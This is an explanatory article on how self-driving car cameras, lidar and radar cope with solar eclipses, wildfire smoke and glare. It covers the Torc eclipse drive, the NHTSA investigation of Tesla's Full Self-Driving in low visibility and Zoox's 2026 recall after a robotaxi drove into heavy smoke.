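# Self-Driving Car Perception in Solar Eclipses, Wildfire Smoke and Other Rare Conditions

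## What do self-driving cars see with, and what counts as a rare condition?

A self-driving car depends on perception, the part of its driving system that turns sensor data into a list of the objects, lanes and signals around it. Perception is mostly done by neural networks, which engineers train on recordings of real and simulated driving. These recordings include plenty of ordinary daylight, night and rain, but little wildfire smoke and almost no solar eclipses. An eclipse blocks sunlight during the day, while smoke fills the air between the car and the objects it has to avoid.

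Self-driving cars carry cameras, and most also carry lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and radar, which does something similar with radio waves. The mix varies by maker. The robotaxi operator Waymo (2024) gave its sixth-generation design 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars, with overlapping views out to 500 metres. Tesla relies on cameras, eight in its current hardware, and rejects lidar as an expensive crutch. Miller traces the history of this dispute back to the 1990s in *Seeing Like a Sedan*.

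### Cameras, lidar and radar

A camera records the light that reaches it and emits none of its own. Its lens focuses that light onto a chip with millions of detectors, one per pixel, and each detector produces a current roughly proportional to the light falling on it. *Emergent Visual Sensors for Autonomous Vehicles* (Li, Moreau and Ibanez-Guzman, 2022) gives the working range as 400 to 700 nanometres, the band that human eyes use. Silicon also responds to near-infrared light, so manufacturers add a filter to block it and keep the colours accurate. Each pixel has a red, green or blue filter and records only that colour, and a processor estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels.

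A camera therefore depends on outside light. The sun provides it by day. At night, Li and colleagues point out, regulations limit the reach of low-beam headlamps to about 60 metres, and beyond that the camera has only street lamps and other vehicles' headlights. A camera also doesn't measure distance, so software has to estimate it by comparing images from two cameras or successive frames.

Lidar brings its own light, usually at 905 nanometres, just past the red end of what people can see, and sometimes at 1,550. The sensor fires a pulse, waits for the reflection and computes the distance *r* from the delay Δ*t* and the speed of light *c*:

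*r* = *c* Δ*t* / 2

We divide by two because the light travels out and back. A pulse that reflects off a pedestrian 50 metres away returns after a third of a microsecond. The sensor sweeps its beams across the scene many times a second to build a point cloud, a set of 3D points with a brightness for each. It works in the dark, though strong sunlight can interfere with the returning signal.

How much light comes back decides whether there is a point at all. Li and Ibanez-Guzman (2020), in *Lidar for Autonomous Driving*, give the received power as approximately

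*P* = *E* × (*cηA* / 2*r*²) × *β* × *T*

where *E* is the energy of the pulse, *η* the efficiency of the system, *A* the area of the receiving lens, *β* the reflectance of the target and *T* the share of light that survives the trip through the air. Two terms matter for what follows. Because of *r*², an object twice as far away returns a quarter of the light. And *T*, close to 1 in clear air, drops when particles scatter or absorb the beam. Turning up the laser is a limited remedy, since eye-safety rules cap its power. Particles also create false points: Dreissig, Scheuble and colleagues (2023), in *Survey on LiDAR Perception in Adverse Weather Conditions*, describe pulses that bounce off airborne matter and return too early, alongside others that never return.

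Radar also sends out a signal and times its return, but at a much longer wavelength. Automotive radars transmit at 77 to 81 gigahertz, within a band that the US communications regulator, the FCC, opened to vehicle radar. Their waves are about 4 millimetres long, more than 4,000 times the wavelength of a 905-nanometre laser. Because the waves are much larger than a grain of dust or a droplet of fog, they pass through with little scattering. According to *Radars for Autonomous Driving* (Srivastav and Mandal, 2023), the delay of the echo gives an object's range, the change in range over a rapid series of measurements gives the speed at which it approaches or recedes, and small differences in arrival time across a row of antennas give its direction.

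Radar's main weakness is measuring direction. A car has room for only a limited number of antennas, so the angular resolution is generally no finer than one degree. Nearby surfaces also reflect radar waves like mirrors, which fills the data with echoes of objects that are not there.

### From a pedestrian to the brakes

Suppose someone steps off the kerb 50 metres ahead of a robotaxi travelling at 50 km/h. In the camera image, the person is a patch of pixels. A spinning lidar of the type Srivastav and Mandal use for comparison takes measurements 0.1 degrees apart horizontally and 0.3 degrees apart vertically. At 50 metres, its points are 9 centimetres apart horizontally and 26 vertically, so roughly 35 to 40 of them land on an adult. A radar with one-degree resolution has a spacing of almost 90 centimetres at that distance, which is wider than the person, so it picks up a faint echo that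 gives good range and speed but hardly any shape.

A detector, a neural network trained on labelled examples, takes in these data and outputs boxes, each with a position, a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the rest of the process in one working system. One component combines camera, lidar and radar data over time into objects. A second, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini model, interprets unusual scenes from the camera images. Waymo's example is a burning vehicle beside a lane that is physically clear, where turning around may be sensible. A further stage predicts what other road users will do and generates a path for the car, and separate onboard software checks that path.

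Tesla uses a single network to turn camera images into driving commands, according to Miller, which makes it harder to tell afterwards whether the car failed to detect something or detected it and responded badly.

The system predicts that the pedestrian's path will cross the car's, and the planner brakes. At a firm 6 metres per second squared, the car stops in about 16 metres, which leaves 34 metres to spare, or two and a half seconds at its initial speed. If smoke hides the person until the gap is 20 metres, the margin shrinks to less than a third of a second. If the detector never produces a box, the prediction and planning software cannot account for the pedestrian at all. Waymo lists independent collision-avoidance systems among its backups. These help with a failed computer or a bad plan, but they also need some sensor to register the obstacle.

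Engineers choose how confident a box must be before the car acts on it. A low bar makes the car brake for phantoms, and a high one makes it miss people. Average precision, a score from 0 to 100, judges the detector across all such choices at once. Say a scene contains four pedestrians and the detector draws five boxes:

| Box, most confident first | Is there a pedestrian? | Share of boxes correct so far |
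|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1 of 1 (1.00) |
| 2 | Yes | 2 of 2 (1.00) |
| 3 | No | 2 of 3 (0.67) |
| 4 | Yes | 3 of 4 (0.75) |
| 5 | No | 3 of 5 (0.60) |

The simplest version of the score assigns each real pedestrian the figure from the row in which the detector found them, or zero if it never did, and averages the results. Here that gives (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 = 0.69, or 69 points. A phantom lowers the score more when the detector is more confident in it, so the same five boxes would have scored only 48 if the phantom in row 3 had been the most confident box.

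Published scores also depend on how closely a box must overlap the true object. *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (Peng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) collects results on K-Radar, a public set of recordings in seven kinds of weather, with a lenient overlap requirement of 30 per cent. The lidar detector PointPillars scores 52.3 in normal weather and 29.7 in heavy snow, while the radar detector RTNH drops only from 49.9 to 44.5. Weather does not necessarily explain every such gap, because the recordings also differ in roads and traffic. For example, VoxelNeXt, another lidar detector in the comparison, scores slightly higher in fog than in normal conditions, even though fog does not help a laser.

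### Who is responsible for noticing

How dangerous it is for a car to miss a pedestrian depends on whether a person is also watching the road. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, uses the industry's numbered levels to make this distinction. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, which a human must supervise at all times. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is in this category, despite its name. At Level 3 and above, an automated driving system performs the whole driving task for a sustained period. A person must still take over on request at Level 3, but passengers in a robotaxi, which is Level 4, have no such duty.

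With driver assistance, the driver can still catch a perception failure, provided they are attentive and can see the road. But smoke thick enough to block a camera's view will usually block the driver's too. A robotaxi has no driver to step in, so its own software has to detect when it can no longer see.

Designers specify an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, light and other conditions in which they intend a system to drive. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) reproduces the definition from the engineering standard SAE J3016, which allows for environmental, geographical and time-of-day limits. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle confined to one area, to daylight and to 25 mph. Safety guidance from the University of York adds that the car must detect when its conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state, either by returning control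 to a driver or by entering a minimal risk condition, which in practice means a safe stop. A loosely written daylight limit based on clock time would still permit driving at one in the afternoon, even if an eclipse had darkened the sky.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it receives in use. People often confuse it with the limits of the operational design domain, but a company can include smoke in that domain without having any training images of smoke. Dreissig and colleagues found that most standard lidar datasets were recorded in favourable weather. Peng and colleagues list 21 public radar datasets with difficult weather or lighting, and three include smoke. Two of those used artificial smoke, and the other comes from open-pit mines.

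Sensors can produce bad data even when nothing in the car is broken. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts the causes of bad sensor data by the safety standard that applies. A cracked lens or a dead pixel is a fault under ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions. Interference from the environment comes under ISO 21448, which covers equipment that works as built but still performs inadequately. A self-test that looks only for defective parts can therefore pass every sensor on a car driving into smoke.

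### How rare is rare?

A total solar eclipse happens somewhere on Earth roughly twice every three years, according to NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency. But the shadow that brings totality, the minutes when the moon completely covers the sun's disc, is often only about fifty miles wide, so most places miss most eclipses. In *The Frequency of Solar Eclipses for a Given Place*, Jones, Mauland-Hus and colleagues (2026) computed the path of every eclipse over 14,999 years and measured how much of each band of latitude the shadow covered. They found that the average time between total eclipses at a given place is 373 years, plus or minus 7 years. NASA's *5000 Years of Total Solar Eclipses* gives an average of 366 years, based on maps of 3,742 eclipse paths.

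Total eclipses recur at very irregular intervals in any given place, so averages mislead. Live Science's *How often do solar eclipses occur?* notes that parts of Missouri, Illinois and Kentucky lay under total eclipses in both 2017 and 2024. Jones and colleagues put the average wait for a partial eclipse at 2.59 years, including those in which the moon barely clips the sun's edge.

A company serving ten widely separated cities should expect a total solar eclipse in one of them about every 37 years, however many cars it runs. The shadow covers all the cars in its path within minutes of one another, but astronomers can predict the date decades ahead.

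The more miles a car or fleet drives, the more often it can expect to meet wildfire smoke. Smoke depends on fuel, wind and season, so its return period can't be calculated from orbits as an eclipse's can, and the rate varies enormously by region. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a car in fire country meets dense smoke once every five million miles. A private owner who drives 13,000 miles a year would need almost 400 years to cover that distance, which makes the event about as rare as a total eclipse. Waymo (2026) reports driving millions of miles a week, and a fleet driving that much would meet dense smoke every few weeks. In reality the encounters would cluster in fire season, with several cars reaching the same smoke on the same afternoon. The robotaxi company Zoox has already had to issue a recall over smoke.

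"Smoke" covers two very different driving conditions. One is regional haze, which can spread over hundreds of kilometres and last for days, too long for an operator to reasonably keep its whole fleet parked. If visibility, the greatest distance at which a dark object still stands out against the sky, is 5 kilometres, a pedestrian 50 metres away loses only about 4 per cent of their contrast. The light is yellower and distant objects are paler, but the information is still in the image. It is uncertain whether a detector trained on clear-air images uses that information well.

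Near a fire, the smoke plume may be a few dozen metres across, with an edge that a car at 50 km/h crosses in a second or two. If visibility inside the plume is 30 metres, a pedestrian 50 metres away does not appear in the camera image, and more training data will not help because the light from the pedestrian never reaches the lens. The car has to recognise the plume early enough to stop before entering it, preferably where it leaves room for fire engines.

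## What has happened when automated cars met smoke or an eclipse?

On 20 June 2026, an empty robotaxi owned by Zoox, an Amazon company, drove into heavy smoke at the scene of a fire, braked hard and stopped. A remote worker then guided it out in reverse. Zoox later recalled the driving software in 105 vehicles.

Other evidence comes from cars with a person in the driving seat. Torc Robotics drove through a partial eclipse in 2017, Waymo and Cruise tested cars in San Francisco during the 2020 wildfires, and the US regulator NHTSA is investigating Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust. The Zoox and Tesla cases are the most informative, because both companies had to answer to the regulator.

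### An eclipse drive in Virginia

During the solar eclipse of 21 August 2017, the moon covered most of the sun over Blacksburg, Virginia, where Torc Robotics was developing self-driving vehicles. The company announced the same day that its car had driven successfully on highways and city streets under a 91 per cent eclipse.

The announcement contains no measurements. Torc did not state how far the car drove, how often a person took over or whether the software detected pedestrians at its usual range. A car can also finish a route without incident despite failing to detect, for example, a cyclist who turns off before their paths cross.

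If Torc meant obscuration, the share of the sun's disc that the moon covers, then 9 per cent of the disc was still visible at the eclipse's maximum. The light would have fallen by about three and a half photographic stops, each a halving, over more than an hour. That is a milder change than driving into a dark tunnel at midday. Torc compared the eclipse with tunnels, traffic lights in direct sunlight and oncoming high beams. Blacksburg did not experience totality, which is far darker.

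Torc's chief executive, Michael Fleming, argued that radar and lidar made the system robust, since cameras, like people, have trouble looking into the sun. He may be right, but every sensor was running during the drive, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed.

Even a flawless drive would prove little about reliability. Suppose a car fails on a share *p* of its eclipse drives. The chance of *n* independent drives without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

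*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After one drive without a failure, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the failure rate per drive is 95 per cent. After ten it is 26 per cent, and it takes about 300 to bring it down to 1 per cent. A large fleet could make 300 drives in an afternoon, but the cars would share the same software and be under much the same sky, so their drives would provide much less evidence than 300 independent tests.

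Developers had further chances in April 2024, when totality crossed Mexico, the United States and Canada, and on 12 August 2026, when it crossed Greenland, Iceland and Spain. The most useful thing a company could publish from such a day would be a comparison of how far away its car first detected each pedestrian and vehicle during the eclipse and on an ordinary day, driving the same route at the same hour.

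### San Francisco under an orange sky

In early September 2020, wildfire smoke above the San Francisco Bay Area filtered out so much blue light that the sky turned orange. Waymo and Cruise, a General Motors affiliate, were both testing self-driving cars in the area, all with backup drivers who could take control. Hawkins spoke to seven of these drivers for *Waymo and Cruise safety drivers face a bleak choice*, an article in The Verge. One described setting up Waymo cars that were covered in ash.

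By 10 September the smoke was thick at street level too. A Waymo backup driver could barely make out the San Francisco skyline from the Bay Bridge. Supervisors redirected crews from Twin Peaks, in the centre of the city, to the Richmond district in the north-west, where they expected better air. At 6:30 that evening, after a full day of driving, the supervisors called the cars back early. Cruise grounded its fleet for five days, starting the same day.

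These decisions were about the smoke's effect on people's lungs, not how well the technology worked. Cruise's message to staff concerned sensitivity to smoke and dust. Waymo told Hawkins that its vehicles counted as safe to operate in wildfire smoke under California's workplace health rules, which don't cover whether a lidar can detect a pedestrian. The drivers complained about the air and about sharing a closed cabin during the pandemic. They reported no perception failures, but the article was not about perception, so this is weak evidence that there were none.

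The view from the bridge gives a rough idea of how bad conditions were for the sensors. A skyline that is barely visible from a few kilometres away indicates regional haze, so the cars were driving in strangely coloured light but not necessarily near a dense plume. Ash can also settle on a sensor's cover, but a crew can wipe it off before setting out.

Waymo often put a second employee in the car to watch the data streams, so it presumably has recordings from that week. Simply counting how often backup drivers took over on smoky days and on clear days, on the same streets, would show whether the haze mattered. The same count would be useful for the Los Angeles fires of January 2025.

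### Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust

Millions of private owners can use Tesla's driver assistance, so it encounters low sun and fog far more often than a test fleet does. Ordinary customers supervise it, rather than trained staff. US rules require companies to report certain crashes involving driver assistance or automated driving, and these reports led to the investigation.

On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving that covered about 2.4 million vehicles. The agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla had entered an area of poor visibility with the system engaged, due to conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One car killed a pedestrian, and another crash reportedly injured someone. According to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, the car that struck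 the pedestrian was a 2021 Model Y, and the other three were Model 3s.

On 18 March 2026, the agency moved to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage. NHTSA must take this step before it can seek a recall, according to Chakraborty (2026), who draws on a Reuters report. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, including newer model years. The number of crashes under investigation had risen to nine, while deaths and injuries stayed at one each. The agency also planned to examine six more recent incidents that might be related.

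The investigation centres on degradation detection, the software that checks whether the car's cameras can still see well enough. Tesla introduced it as part of the move away from radar, which the company began removing from its cars in mid-2021. In the crashes that investigators reviewed for NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the system failed to recognise that the cameras were impaired, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers also revealed more crashes. In each of those, Full Self-Driving had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

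Failing to detect a vehicle and failing to detect a loss of visibility are separate failures, and together they are worse than either alone. A warning about poor visibility gives the driver a chance to look for what the cameras have missed, but a driver who gets no warning may assume that the system is detecting everything on the road.

Tesla started developing an update to the degradation software on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash and seven months after the crash happened. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. In April 2025 the company announced a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. NHTSA's closing notice on the first phase (2026) includes this statement, but the agency did not yet know when Tesla had deployed the degradation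 update or which cars had it.

The nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles don't give a crash rate, because nobody outside Tesla knows how many miles those vehicles drove in fog or glare with the system on. Tesla told the agency that gaps in its data and labelling kept it from identifying relevant crashes consistently, so the count may be too low. A collection of crashes will also overstate how often warnings fail, because it leaves out the cases where a timely warning prevented a crash. The nine cases do show that the failure happens on public roads, in conditions as common as low sun.

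NHTSA's examples of these conditions were glare, fog and dust, not smoke. The findings are still relevant to smoke because, like fog and dust, it puts particles between the camera and the road. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter of 2 July 2026, the agency later told Tesla to supply the greatest distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare.

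Several of the requests require Tesla to state how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view after whatever is obscuring it comes into sight, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it hands over control. At 100 km/h a car covers 28 metres a second. If the software needed two seconds to recognise fog and one more to sound an alert, and the driver needed another two to react, the car would travel about 140 metres before the driver braked. In dense fog, the driver might not see a stopped vehicle until it was much closer than that.

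NHTSA also asked why, in 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. Tesla might have had a reasonable motive, since drivers learn to ignore an alarm that goes off too often. In a related request, the agency asked what Tesla had done since April 2023 to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the unnecessary braking they cause, and whether those changes led the system to miss more real cases.

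The agency also requests the emails, test records and meeting notes behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to how Tesla understood the limits of a camera-only system. The title is suggestive, but the document could be anything from an engineer's complaint to a summary of test results.

The letter lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each is accurate. Musk had written that the system "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post about its trouble with fog, rain and direct sunlight. Tesla had argued that its cars can react safely to any strange scenario, however rare, because together they drive half a million miles every three and a half minutes. A larger fleet does encounter more rare events, but the company has to find them in its data before it can learn from them, and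 Tesla had told the same agency that it could not consistently identify even its relevant crashes.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. A week earlier, Tesla asked for more time on eight of the 24 requests, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for those eight to 23 September. The delayed requests include the details of each crash, the radar document, photon counting and the full list of driver alerts. The performance figures for smoke were still due in August.

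The investigation was still under way in October 2026, when Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reviewed the federal scrutiny of Tesla. The article also reports a driver's account of a near miss in fog. The driver said that Full Self-Driving failed to slow for a railway crossing while a train was passing through, and that they swerved at the last moment.

### Zoox at a fire scene

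On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox car entered an active fire scene that was obscured by smoke and had not been closed off with cones. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, then stopped. A "teleguidance tactician", Zoox's term for a member of its remote staff, guided it as it reversed. First responders then placed cones across two of the three through-lanes. Zoox's vehicles have no steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger could not have corrected the mistake. Zoox identified no injuries. It described the event in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the form that manufacturers file to notify the agency of a safety defect.

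The form does not name the city, but TNW's *Amazon's Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* places the event in Las Vegas. The form also does not identify what was burning. Nothing in it suggests a wildfire, but dense smoke from a building or a vehicle poses much the same problem for a sensor.

Hard braking and steering at that point suggest that the car registered something only once it was inside. This could have happened in at least two ways. The software may not have recognised the smoke, or it may have recognised it and carried on as though the way were clear. Zoox's statement that the software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke" covers both. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026), the agency's acknowledgement of the recall, describes the problem more narrowly as a failure to detect the smoke, which allowed the car into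 an area of low visibility. Zoox investigated the root cause but did not disclose it in the form.

In both versions, the defect is that the car went in at all. The cones that appeared afterwards would have been a familiar signal to stay out.

The dates show how quickly Zoox responded:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 23 April | Zoox starts running the software that it later recalls |
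| 20 June | The car enters the fire scene |
| 22 June | Zoox begins investigating and developing an update |
| 25 June | Zoox notifies NHTSA, as its federal exemption requires |
| 7 July | Zoox's safety committee decides to file a recall |
| 8 July | NHTSA writes to all driverless car developers about emergency scenes |
| 15 July | Zoox releases the new software to its cars |
| 16 July | Submission date on the published recall form |

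The documents differ slightly on the date of Zoox's report, which NHTSA lists as 8 July. Either way, the safety committee decided on the recall a day before the agency sent its letter, so the letter didn't prompt it, though Zoox had been discussing the event with the agency since late June.

Zoox owns the entire fleet and had no customers to notify, so it carried out the recall by installing new software itself. The recall covered the 105 vehicles that ran the affected version, only one of which is known to have driven into smoke. Before the update was ready, Zoox strengthened its existing measures for keeping cars away from active fires. Keeping cars away from a fire depends on knowing where it is, which an operator may not know in the first minutes after it starts.

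Zoox described the update as an enhancement of an "existing capability" to detect and respond to heavy smoke, so the car drove in even though the company had anticipated smoke to some extent. Zoox included no test results for the new version in its filing, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how much better it is.

### One event or a pattern?

After reviewing its records, Zoox concluded that this was "the only event of this kind" it had experienced. That same month, however, in a letter to driverless car developers on 8 July, the regulator NHTSA (2026) wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'", the industry's term for unusual situations at the limits of what a system can handle. Jonathan Morrison, the agency's head, described a clear pattern over several months of driverless cars entering active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing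 to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and cones.

The two statements can both be true, because Zoox was counting only events like its own, in which a car failed to respond to heavy smoke, while Morrison was counting every kind of interference with emergency crews, by every company. He gave no total and did not say how many cases involved smoke, so his letter is evidence that emergency scenes are a common problem, but only weak evidence that smoke is.

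Fleet size also matters, because something that has happened once to a small operator can easily become routine for a large one. Suppose, for illustration, that Zoox's 105 cars had been driving for a full year and had one such event between them. At the same rate per car, Waymo's fleet, which TNW puts at about 4,000 vehicles, would have one roughly every ten days. A rate based on a single event is very uncertain, and the usual 95 per cent range runs from about one every two days to about one a year. Waymo's cars also have different sensors and software, so they may do much better or worse.

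The recall form also omits the number of times Zoox's cars had encountered smoky fire scenes, although Zoox reviewed the "nature and frequency of similar events". Readers therefore can't calculate how often the software failed. It usually worked if the cars had passed fifty such scenes and entered one, but it had failed every time if this was the first dense smoke that any of them had encountered.

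NHTSA called the inability to handle emergency scenes a "functional insufficiency", a term from the safety standard ISO 21448. The standard covers shortcomings other than malfunctions, so developers cannot excuse the failure by saying that nothing on the car was broken. The letter set no technical requirement. Morrison announced meetings with developers, to take place by the end of July, to hear their solutions. TNW misreported that date as a deadline for fixing the problem.

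NHTSA also had no federal performance test to cite. In *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the press release that accompanied the letter, the agency announced that it had begun developing performance standards for automated vehicles and drafting its first major safety guidance for their developers since 2017. In the meantime, it relies largely on investigations and recalls. Digital Trends points out that this can mean some risks become visible only once the vehicles are on the road.

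## What does a solar eclipse do to cameras and lidar?

A total solar eclipse dims daylight by a factor of about 20,000, and a camera has to compensate for almost all of that drop. Most of the dimming happens in the last minute before totality, a stage that Torc's drive in Virginia never reached. Lidar emits its own light, so it should work at least as well as on an ordinary day.

### How the light changes

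Lux measures the light falling on a surface. In *How Dark Does It Get During a Total Solar Eclipse?*, Fienberg describes a typical eclipse around noon under a clear sky. The light starts at about 100,000 lux. Over an hour later, when the moon covers 99 per cent of the sun's disc, it has fallen to 1,000 lux, roughly the level of an overcast day. The moon then covers the last 1 per cent in barely a minute, and the light drops to about 5 lux.

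If *E*₀ is the light level before the eclipse and *E* the level now, the loss in photographic stops is

stops = log₂(*E*₀ / *E*)

For the 91 per cent eclipse in Virginia, this is log₂(1 / 0.09), or 3.5 stops.

| Share of the disc covered | Light level (lux) | Stops lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100,000 | 0 |
| 75% | 25,000 | 2 |
| 91% | 9,000 | 3.5 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 6.6 |
| 99.9% | 100 | 10 |
| 100% (totality) | 5 | 14.3 |

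The figures for 91 and 99.9 per cent are based on light falling in proportion to the sun's visible area. It actually falls a little faster, because the sun's edge is dimmer than its centre. The edge is also redder, so daylight changes colour as the crescent narrows.

In *Measurements of spectral irradiance during the solar eclipse of 21 August 2017*, Bernhard and Petkov (2019) found that visible light at a park in Oregon fell by a factor of 11,460, or 13.5 stops, during totality. This is within one stop of Fienberg's estimate. Other eclipses can be darker. Stellar Scenes' *Change of sky brightness during Total Solar Eclipse (Aug 21, 2017)* reports a photographer's measurements, with a minimum of 12.7 lux under a clear sky in Oregon and 1.0 lux under cloud in Shanghai in 2009. The moon's shadow was also much wider in Shanghai, so the sunlit land outside it, which supplies much of the light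 during totality, was further away.

In Oregon the partial phase took 73 minutes and totality lasted 85 seconds. Bernhard and Petkov found that visible light dropped about tenfold in the final half-minute before totality, which means it halved every nine seconds. Fienberg's figures for the last minute imply that it halved every eight seconds. Daylight returns just as quickly after totality.

A tunnel can be a harsher test for a camera than a total eclipse. *Learned Camera Gain and Exposure Control for Improved Visual Feature Detection* (2021) puts the change in light at tunnel entrances and exits at up to 120 decibels. That is about 20 stops, at roughly 6 decibels per stop, compared with 14 for totality. The change will be smaller in a well-lit tunnel, but it takes only a second or two. The researchers' training route in London, Ontario, included two tunnels about 80 metres long, each of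 which a car at 50 km/h would enter and leave within six seconds.

Dusk gets as dark as a total eclipse, but far more slowly. NASA's *measuring dimming daylight* compares totality to the twilight about 30 minutes after sunset, so any car that drives through the evening has already operated at that light level.

### How a camera keeps up

The brightness of a pixel depends on three things:

brightness ∝ *E* × *t* × *g*

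where *E* is the light reaching the scene, *t* the exposure time and *g* the gain, which is how much the electronics amplify the signal. The lens opening matters too, but on car cameras it is usually fixed. Automatic exposure adjusts *t* and *g* to keep the picture from becoming too dark or too bright. According to *Active Illumination Control in Low-Light Environments using NightHawk* (2025), the usual aim is an average pixel brightness of around 50 per cent of the maximum.

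Suppose a camera uses an exposure of 0.1 milliseconds in full sun and has a maximum exposure of 10 milliseconds. Totality reduces the light by a factor of 20,000. Lengthening the exposure makes up a factor of 100, so the gain has to increase by a factor of 200 to make up the rest.

The longer exposure causes motion blur. A cyclist crossing the road at 5 metres a second moves 5 centimetres in 10 milliseconds. If each pixel covers 0.03 degrees, that movement blurs the cyclist's edges by about five pixels at 20 metres. A person half a metre wide spans nearly 50 pixels at that distance, so the outline is softer but still clear.

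Noise is likely to be the bigger problem. Photons arrive at random, so if a pixel collects *N* on average, the count will fluctuate by about √*N*. If a pixel collects 10,000 photons in full sun, the fluctuation is 100, or 1 per cent. In totality, even with the longer exposure, it collects only 50, and the fluctuation is about 7, or 14 per cent. Gain amplifies the signal and the noise together, so it brightens the picture without making it cleaner. A nearby car covers enough pixels for the noise to average out, but a distant pedestrian may not.

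These numbers are illustrative, and a real camera may do better or worse. But the same calculation applies every evening, so an eclipse is no harder for the sensor to handle than twilight.

The exposure software should also be able to keep up with the speed of the change. At 30 frames a second, a camera takes roughly 250 pictures while the light halves, so each frame is only about 0.3 per cent darker than the one before. Human eyes adapt more slowly, which Fienberg thinks is why totality feels as dark as night when it is closer to twilight.

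Sudden brightening is harder on a camera than sudden darkening. *JOCA* (2025), a study of cameras designed together with their exposure software, includes simulated scenes that switch abruptly between day and night. A simple controller that relied on the previous frame's brightness often produced washed-out images when the scene became bright. After a switch to darkness, all the methods did about as well as in constant darkness. By analogy, the end of totality is riskier for a camera than the beginning. But the light changes more gradually in an eclipse than in the simulation, giving even a simple controller hundreds of frames to adjust.

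### Contrast within the picture

Automatic exposure can brighten or darken a whole image, but not both at once. A camera's dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and darkest things it can record in one picture. Anything outside that range comes out solid white or solid black. *High Speed and High Dynamic Range Video with an Event Camera* (2019) gives 60 decibels for conventional cameras, a ratio of 1,000 to 1, or 10 stops. Many car cameras extend the range by combining long and short exposures.

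Zeus, a self-driving car built for a student competition, ran into this limit in a 10-metre tunnel. *Zeus* (2020) reports that the car had detected green traffic lights ahead before it entered. Inside, the camera adjusted to the dark walls, everything beyond the exit became overexposed, and the car slowed down unnecessarily. The team suggested using cameras with a wider dynamic range, several cameras at different exposures, or software that anticipates tunnels.

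Totality has a milder version of the same layout. The sky overhead is dark, but the horizon glows with sunset colours in every direction because the land beyond the moon's shadow is still in daylight. A camera that sets its exposure for a dark road might overexpose this bright band and any traffic light in front of it. This is an inference from Zeus's experience. Bernhard and Petkov measured the light arriving from the whole sky, so their data can't be used to work out how much brighter the horizon was than the road.

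Just before totality, the sun can still overexpose part of a camera's image. The remaining crescent is nearly as bright, for its size, as the full sun, while the road has become much darker. Biospherical Instruments' *2017 Solar Eclipse* includes a photograph taken about one minute before totality, in which the sun is so overexposed that it still looks round. The light that spreads from the crescent across the rest of the image matters more for a car. This glare should be no worse than on an ordinary day with the sun in the same position, because the total sunlight striking the lens has fallen roughly in step with the light on the road.

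A low sun can cause problems for cameras even without an eclipse. ON Semiconductor (2019), which makes image sensors for cars, lists sunrise and sunset, when the sun is directly ahead, among the hardest conditions to test in a laboratory. During the 2017 eclipse in Oregon, the sun was about 42 degrees above the horizon at totality, probably too high to be in view of many forward-facing cameras. It was more likely to be in view in France during the August 2026 eclipse, when Motor1 (*Eclipse du 12 août*, 2026) expected the moon to cover about 90 per cent of the sun shortly before sunset.

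During totality the sun's faint outer atmosphere, the corona, becomes visible. Singh and Arora (2026) report in *The Fleeting Laboratory* that it is five to nine orders of magnitude fainter than the sun's disc. Its brightness also varies enormously from the inside out, so the volunteers in *Citizen CATE 2024* (2025) combined eight exposures, from 0.13 to 400 milliseconds, to capture it. A self-driving car doesn't need that detail, so its cameras can overexpose the corona as long as the road is well exposed.

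Shadows also change. In the partial phase, the gaps between leaves project small crescents on the ground instead of round spots, and in totality the sharp shadows vanish. Faint moving stripes called shadow bands can also cross the ground near totality. *A Quantitative Image-Processing Framework for Eclipse Shadow Band Analysis* (Conti, 2026) reports detecting them in video from consumer cameras, so a car's camera could presumably record them too. It is unknown whether lane-detection software would mistake them for road markings, but this seems unlikely to matter much because the bands are brief and don't always appear. *An Eclipse-Ballooning Study of Shadow Bands During the April 2024 Total Eclipse* (Clark, 2026) reports no sign of them in the upper air over Texas or Vermont, though cloud prevented useful measurements on the ground in Texas.

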